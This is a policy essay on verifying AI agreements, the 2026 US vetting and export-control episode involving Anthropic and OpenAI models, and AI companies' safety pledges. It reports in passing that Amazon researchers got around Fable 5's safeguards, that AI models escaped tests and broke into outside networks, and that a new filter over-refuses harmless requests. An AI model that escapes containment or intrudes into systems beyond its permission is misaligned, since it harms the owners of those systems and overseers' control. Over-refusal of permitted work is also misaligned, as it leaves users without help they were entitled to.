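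But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. That May, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Xi was bringing the armed forces, including their hackers, under tighter central control. FireEye treated the understanding as one influence among several. It may have mattered somewhat more than the dates suggest, because the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, when Beijing knew that sanctions were possible and a summit was near. If so, the threat of sanctions was at least as important as what China promised.

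FireEye's count also included only the intrusions it found, and fewer discoveries can mean that hackers have become more careful. FireEye noticed that the remaining groups were more selective in their targets. A company may not know that a skilled hacker has stolen its designs, whereas a seismologist in 1960 at least knew that a tremor had occurred and had to decide what caused it.

For the same reason, nobody can say when the restraint ended. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued, and that November a senior official of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December American prosecutors charged two men with working for China's Ministry of State Security in a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. According to the indictment, the campaign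 began in about 2014, so some of the theft may have continued during the supposed pause. China denied the charges. The principle survived, at least on paper, because the leaders of the G20 countries had endorsed it in November 2015.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

Large data centres are the part of AI development most like battleships, because they are visible from above and take many months to build. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the capacity of the largest American ones, using satellite images, building permits and company documents. The cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside can use. A government with its own satellites can presumably make better estimates.

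Observers can't tell by looking at a data center what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Current training methods make these two uses look more alike. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewards the good answers, so much of the work is running the model, as it would be for a customer.

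| Activity | What outsiders can see | What a closer check might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Land, power supply and cooling | The layout and security of the site |
| Training a model | Little beyond what the developer chooses to publish | Methods, data and the model itself |
| Using it inside the company | Almost nothing, unless someone on the inside reports it | Research plans and unreleased products |
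| Releasing it | How it behaves, which rivals can test at once | Little that the release has not exposed already |

Companies can finish training a model long before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned that companies might keep their most capable systems for internal use, above all to speed up their own research, while outsiders judged progress by older public models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this delay lets a company race in secret. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This helps the state, but the developers write the summaries themselves and their rivals do not receive them.

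Even a model's release now reveals less about its capabilities than it used to. A Chinese official who had no access to Claude Mythos but wanted to know what it could do had to take Anthropic's word, rely on accounts from those with access, or try to steal the model.

A promise not to release a certain kind of model resembles the 1963 test ban treaty. Others can check it from outside, and it protects the public from the most direct harm, but the developer remains free to build and use the model in private. If the main danger is that criminals will get hold of the model, the promise may be enough. It does much less to stop a company or government from gaining a decisive advantage from a system it never sells.

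Rivals would probably need an open deal, in Coe and Vaynman's sense, to limit training or internal use, and here the trade-off looks severe. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a visitor with enough access could copy, whereas an inspector could not take a Soviet missile home. The developer's methods would be almost as valuable to a competitor. Military and intelligence agencies in both the United States and China also use commercial models, so some of the same computers may hold state secrets.

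Engineers are looking for an equivalent of the 1987 missile sensor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale AI work while keeping it confidential. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. In principle, such a device could confirm that a computation stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the model. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these tools do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them. The whistleblower programmes need less engineering but depend on employees being willing to speak, which is harder to expect in an authoritarian state.

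Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the trade-off. A third party can inspect and report only whether each side is following the rules, which is roughly the idea behind placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. That may work between American competitors, whose secrets are mostly commercial. But Washington and Beijing would each have to believe the other could not recruit the inspectors, and the CIA's reported use of inspection teams in Iraq gives China reason for doubt. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside. American developers publish more, and their staff talk to reporters, so China can probably learn more about American AI without inspectors than the United States can about Chinese AI.

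The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests suggests that a pause in AI training could end with little warning. Soviet designers kept working throughout the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing within two days of announcing that it would. Rivals who had agreed to pause training could watch each other for new power lines and cooling towers, but a company that had kept its chips and engineers could resume training without building either.

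## Government pressure behind voluntary promises: the 2026 review of new AI models in the United States

Rival governments have to study each other's data centres from outside, but the US government can ask an American company to hand over a new model for testing, and it may be able to stop the company from selling a model it considers dangerous. In the summer of 2026 it did both, although its reviews were officially voluntary.

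### From Mythos to the June order

The Trump administration had resisted most AI safety rules until April, when Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos's hacking ability. By the end of the month, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had met technology companies and their trade groups to discuss the danger. Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. The White House also objected when Anthropic proposed to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos.

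In early May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help CAISI expand its work "in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who reportedly lost the job after four days. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website without giving a reason, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted. The agreements may well have stayed in force.

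According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the planned review system to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can be sold. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the policy could weaken the country's technological lead, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. He signed an order on 2 June.

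The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

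The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with its trusted partners, though news reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it, so the whole wait could be longer than a month.

The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only means that officials cannot cite that section as their authority for a licensing system. They keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves those powers. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing with this order anyway, because he would have needed to base it on a statute. The order invoked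 no statute, but the Commerce Department invoked one ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. A small group of security partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

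At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

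Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public rule-making. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, to control sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that the bureau does not publish these letters and that they often come before a broader public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

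In this area of law, a company can "export" technology without sending it abroad. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to Canada. This is why a rule about exports also covered Anthropic's own staff.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The other was a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if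 Anthropic did not comply.

Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis in what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The bureau had also issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not yet cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal framework plausible on its face, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review said the export rules might be a "strained fit".

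Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. By the end of the month the Commerce Department had withdrawn the controls, which left much less for a court to decide.

### What Anthropic had been asked to do

Both sides agree that the dispute arose because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and whether Anthropic had a chance to deal with it before the letter arrived.

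Rozenshtein summarised the government's side as given by David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and he presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, neither mentions nor denies such a request. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that other public models could find the same minor weaknesses. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with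 Amazon's report could repeat them on the other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

Kessler declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic, the only public source for CAISI's view, wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a gap, and CAISI may have formed this opinion after 12 June.

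Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question, because it named the models it had compared and the government published no evaluation. The only evidence that the company refused a request is Sacks's claim, to which Anthropic has not responded.

### The terms on which the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. His letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models, but he did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's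 Mythos* (2026).

A third letter on 30 June lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to the main terms that Spencer Fane quoted from the letter, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

The letters of 26 and 30 June both allowed Commerce to revise its decision. In the first, Lutnick kept the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The second also allowed Commerce to reimpose them "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", which attached a penalty to a set of loosely worded promises. The government would decide by itself whether Anthropic had broken those promises, and Spencer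 Fane found no criteria in the letter for that decision and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Nor is it clear exactly what Anthropic promised. *Redeploying Fable 5* lists four commitments where the letter has three:

- early access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- quick reports on serious ways around those safeguards and on patterns of misuse;
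- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. If it later cut the computing power it lends to government researchers, officials might call that a breach, and the company could reply that the letter never mentioned computing power. A similar disagreement over what had been promised led to tariffs after the 1986 chip agreement.

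This was a bargain by Lipson's test, since Anthropic gave access and effort in return for the use of its own product. It also had to change the product by training a new filter, which blocks the disputed technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Such refusals can also harm security. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House described one case in their letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American ones refused too many of the requests involved.

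### OpenAI receives a request

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone at once, but at the government's request it began with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

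OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process". Its wording does not make clear whether officials approved each partner or only received a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners and that OpenAI had acted under pressure. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

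No order against OpenAI has come to light. American lawyers call this kind of pressure *jawboning*, where an official pushes a private company to do something without a legal order. It works better when the company has just seen what may happen to a firm that displeases the government.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company expects a short delay to cost it $40 million and a forced shutdown to cost $400 million. It should accept a request to delay if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 10 percentage points. In May an executive might have put that increase at 2 points, because the government had never shut down an AI model. By late June she might have put it at 20, and should then have accepted a request she would have refused in May.

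The calculation depends on how much cooperating lowers a company's risk of a shutdown, so the dispute over Sacks's account affects other companies too. If Anthropic lost its models because it refused a request, its competitors learned that cooperating would protect them, but if the government tested and approved Fable 5 and then shut it down anyway, they learned that cooperating might not help much. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 20 per cent for a company that refuses and 15 per cent for one that cooperates. Refusing then adds only $20 million to the expected loss, which is less than the $40 million the delay would cost, so the company would do better to refuse. False alarms weakened the promise between companies A and B for the same reason.

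A request has advantages for the government too. It doesn't need a legal basis, which is useful when the basis for an order is as uncertain as it was in June, and a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court. But carrying out the threat behind the request would harm the government's own interests. Rozenshtein expected a long ban on a leading model to damage confidence in the whole American industry. The senators wrote that one Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. A government that shut down every developer's models would help the foreign competitors it wants to hold back.

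The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It surely did, but that does not show how much the example influenced OpenAI. The company had called for a stronger CAISI in early June, so it was not opposed to government testing. It also wanted a say in the framework officials were designing. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing in May, before the government had used export controls on any company's model, though after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use. Altman's post is good evidence that the request changed OpenAI's plans, but nobody outside the company can say whether the request would have done so without the events of 12 June.

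Kessler came close to stating the threat openly. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June order.

### The framework of August

A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. The next day, officials explained it to invited companies. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the public doesn't know what, if anything, each company signed.

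Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. In *Inside Trump's AI framework*, they said that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and no single office would be in charge. The officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

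The exemption for open models is the best-supported detail, because *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it. Anyone can download and run an open model, so nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. This seems to make a check before release more important for open models than for closed ones. But the leading American developers keep their best models closed, and a strict rule for open models might push users towards Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both kinds, took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It is not known whether he influenced the exemption.

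The trusted partners are also unnamed, and it is unclear whether any foreign government qualifies. Being chosen is valuable because a bank that gets a new model a month early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool, and a software company can start building products on it before its competitors do. The order lets developers and officials choose the partners together but does not specify how.

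Companies have trouble planning around such rules because the thresholds are classified, and under the order officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it may not know how close its next model will come to the threshold. Many companies with less advanced systems are likely to fall outside the framework, according to the people who spoke to Axios.

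The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. Little is public about how officials have used the framework since August. Developers have no duty to announce that officials reviewed a model and raised no objections, so a lack of announcements this autumn could mean that the reviews are running smoothly or that few have taken place.

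### Did CAISI have to stop publishing?

Independent test results would let outsiders judge whether the government was right to hold a model back. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. The Journal's story, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

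Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross about the reports and asked him to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His letter shows that he took them seriously, but it adds no new evidence (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

If there was a pause, it was partial or temporary. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists among its publications CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The developer released both models after the reported instruction, on 16 June and 14 August. The assessments may have been less complete than earlier ones. In an August letter, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on whether Chinese models manipulate content.

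Officials probably told CAISI to hold back some reports in June, though none has confirmed it. Publishing the faults of Chinese models fits the administration's aims. Findings on American models matter more here, because they could support or undermine a decision to shut one down. The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to NIST's page, the center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. The NSA and other agencies are responsible for the classified tests in the June order.

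### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration maintains that the review is voluntary. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised to work "hand-in-hand" with industry and denied being "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Center for American Progress argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". It says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, which together amount to a licence. Spencer Fane similarly judged that the June letter made compliance "functionally mandatory".

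A licence is a permission without which the law forbids an act. The cases of 2026 fit that description to different degrees.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for all foreign access | Asked for a limited release | Invites developers to submit models |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil | None known | None known |
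| Published criteria | None | None | None |
| Delay | 18 days under export controls | 12 days from preview to approval | Up to 30 days, then an unstated time with partners |
| Outcome | Controls lifted, with a right to reimpose them | Approval for a broad launch | Not publicly known |

Anthropic faced a literal licence requirement, although it was for exports and applied to only two models. Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That is the language of a licensing authority, and it is hard to reconcile with the order of 2 June, even if the order did not forbid it.

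GPT-5.6 is a weaker case. The law did not require OpenAI to get approval, and the company could have released the model and contested any letter that followed. But it waited for approval from officials who had just demonstrated their power. For a company that needed to keep its customers, this differed little in practice from needing a licence.

The claim that developers cannot release a model without permission is hardest to support for the framework itself. Nobody has reported that it includes a penalty, and it leaves out open models, which a government trying to control every release would be unlikely to exempt. The government also reportedly had no plans in June to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. Critics can answer that Kessler's remark serves as the penalty and that a threat used selectively is worse than a rule. They may be right, but the evidence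 since August is too limited to establish the claim.

A normal licensing system would treat companies better in some ways, because it would have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and would apply equally to competitors. Anthropic complained in June that these things were missing. The company accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. The senators also wanted a statute, and in the meantime they asked how officials record the changes they request informally when an export control may be coming. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

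A developer could test the White House's claim that the review is voluntary by releasing a covered model without submitting it. If Commerce did nothing, that would be good evidence for the claim. If Commerce quickly sent an "is informed" letter, a court might finally have to decide whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export.

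## What AI companies pledged to governments from 2023 to 2026 and what they did

In November 2023 the British government wanted to test American companies' new AI models before release. It had no power over them like the export controls the US government could use to back its requests in 2026, so it relied on their word. People still disagree about what the companies had promised.

### The Bletchley promise

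Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. He said that like-minded governments and AI companies would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Press coverage named Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its laboratory DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. These companies had reportedly agreed to deepen the access they already gave a government taskforce, which was about to become the AI Safety Institute.

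The government's press release was worded more cautiously. It said governments and companies had "recognised" that both had a role in testing, including "collaborating on testing the next generation of AI models" before and after deployment. A company could arguably meet that description by discussing test methods with officials, or by handing over a model a month after its launch. The government published a chair's summary of the session on testing, but no document signed by the companies. Outsiders could not look up which models the promise covered, how early the institute would get them or what would happen if it found a danger.

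The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that AI companies were asking the institute how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The government told the newspaper that companies had signed up to testing before release. In April Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the institute early access to the models they were about to launch. Anthropic had released new models in March without the institute testing them first, while Google DeepMind had allowed some testing of Gemini before its full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", which leaves it unclear whether the company had promised to allow it.

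The companies probably agreed to something, because none of those quoted disputed Sunak's account. But this is limited evidence, since a company that hopes for light regulation has little reason to contradict a prime minister in public. Sunak had reason to present the summit as a success and may have described a friendly discussion as an agreement. If the companies made an oral promise and left the details for later, most of them broke its spirit in early 2024, but nobody can point to a specific term they broke. Lipson's test, which looks for talk of betrayal, helps little here because the government still needed the companies' cooperation and had reason not to accuse them.

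Access improved later in 2024. The British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. By then, both companies had signed agreements with the American institute.

### Eight promises to the White House

The Biden administration had obtained a written pledge a few months before Bletchley. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) named seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

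- test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
- report publicly on what their systems can do and where they fall short;
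- carry out research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The full text was narrower than this summary. In the July version, the promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison for new signers to the company's own best model, so their promises could cover a model weaker than GPT-4.

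The watermark promise shows why the exact wording matters. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a tool to mark text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. This did not breach the promise, because the full commitment covers only audio and visual content. The White House summary refers to AI-generated "content", so anyone who had read only that could reasonably have called it a breach.

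### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, using only what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on that measure.

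A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, because describing its security would help attackers. The low score on weights therefore strongly suggests that the public could not check whether the companies had neglected security, but it is only weak evidence that they had.

The method can even rank companies in the wrong order. A company that does nine of the ten things on a list but publishes evidence of only three would score 30 per cent, while one that does five and publishes evidence of all five would score 50. High scores can also mislead, because a company can describe a procedure that its staff rarely follow. A rubric also has to turn loose promises into exact criteria, and a company could object that it never agreed to them.

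Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that companies disclose how they meet each promise, in a form others can verify. That would make future scores a better measure of conduct, at least for promises where disclosure creates no risk.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul, and four others joined later. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining this.

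Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework. In 2025 METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted 12 companies with such policies, including the largest American developers. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit. The draft applied to systems that xAI was not yet developing. The company promised a revised version within three months but took about six. It faced criticism but no known penalty.

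*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. The companies had not promised to meet these criteria, so the low scores do not show that they broke their word. But nearly all of them did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, so nobody can tell when their promise to stop applies.

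Even the ordinary reporting duties led to a dispute. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version "experimental" and said it was honouring its commitments. If the reports were meant to inform people before they used a model, the parliamentarians had the better argument, because the public could already use this one. But the Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models.

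### Promises that companies withdrew

A company can also withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Hegseth met Amodei about military use of Claude on the same day, but the Pentagon dispute concerned different red lines.

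Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also wrote that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

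Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that risk could now rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. He saw the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. A second objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise under the pressure the promise was meant to resist. Competition was the most likely reason the company would want to continue before its safeguards were ready, and that was foreseeable in 2023.

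Kaplan's argument is strongest if a pause by Anthropic would not slow anyone else down. The company would lose influence and income while the danger stayed much the same, which is the "sucker's payoff" in the game described earlier. The argument is weaker if a pause would alarm governments or encourage rivals to follow, and nobody knows whether it would. Anthropic made the promise without getting equal restraint in return, so in Lipson's terms it was a commitment and not an agreement, and Anthropic owed its rivals nothing under it. But the public lost a fairly clear line, and the new conditions for a delay depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe about the company's position.

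Other companies had already loosened their promises. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI announced the change and met other conditions. Anthropic appeared to withdraw from the 2023 White House commitments when it took a page about them off its website in early 2025, but after watchdogs noticed, it said it still stood by them.

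### The accord of 29 September 2026

The Trump administration's own pledge began with a private conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat together at the September state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it, as Stan reported in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). About five days after the dinner, Trump and six companies signed the text at a White House lunch.

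The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. More than 30 people were at the table, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign, and neither is known to have explained why.

The document has fewer than 400 words. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its four commitments, which the signers call layers of controls and audits. Each company is to:

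- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

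The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They acknowledged that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but promised to take them either way.

Most of these commitments concern procedures. Only the clause on hacking concerns what a model does, and it responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The clause does not settle whether another such incident would break the commitment. A critic could say that the company failed to "ensure" that its models behave, and the company could reply that it had good controls and that no control is perfect.

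The case for the accord is that it makes a company's directors responsible for hearing safety warnings. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. An internal team can do little when executives ignore it, but a board committee that receives the team's reports directly might be able to act. The outside auditor gives directors a second source of information.

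One objection to the accord is that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised them before, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Outside testing, for example, was in the 2023 pledge. The four commitments also do not require a company to publish an auditor's findings, and they set no penalty for a breach. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that ignored the principles. He also thought such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while demands for regulation were growing, so a company that broke the accord might bring on the law it wanted to avoid.

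Trump called the accord "morally binding" and defended self-policing. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball. Ordinary inspectors would find it hard, but the accord depends on outside auditors who can understand the models, and a government could hire the same people. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

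### The deadlines set in December

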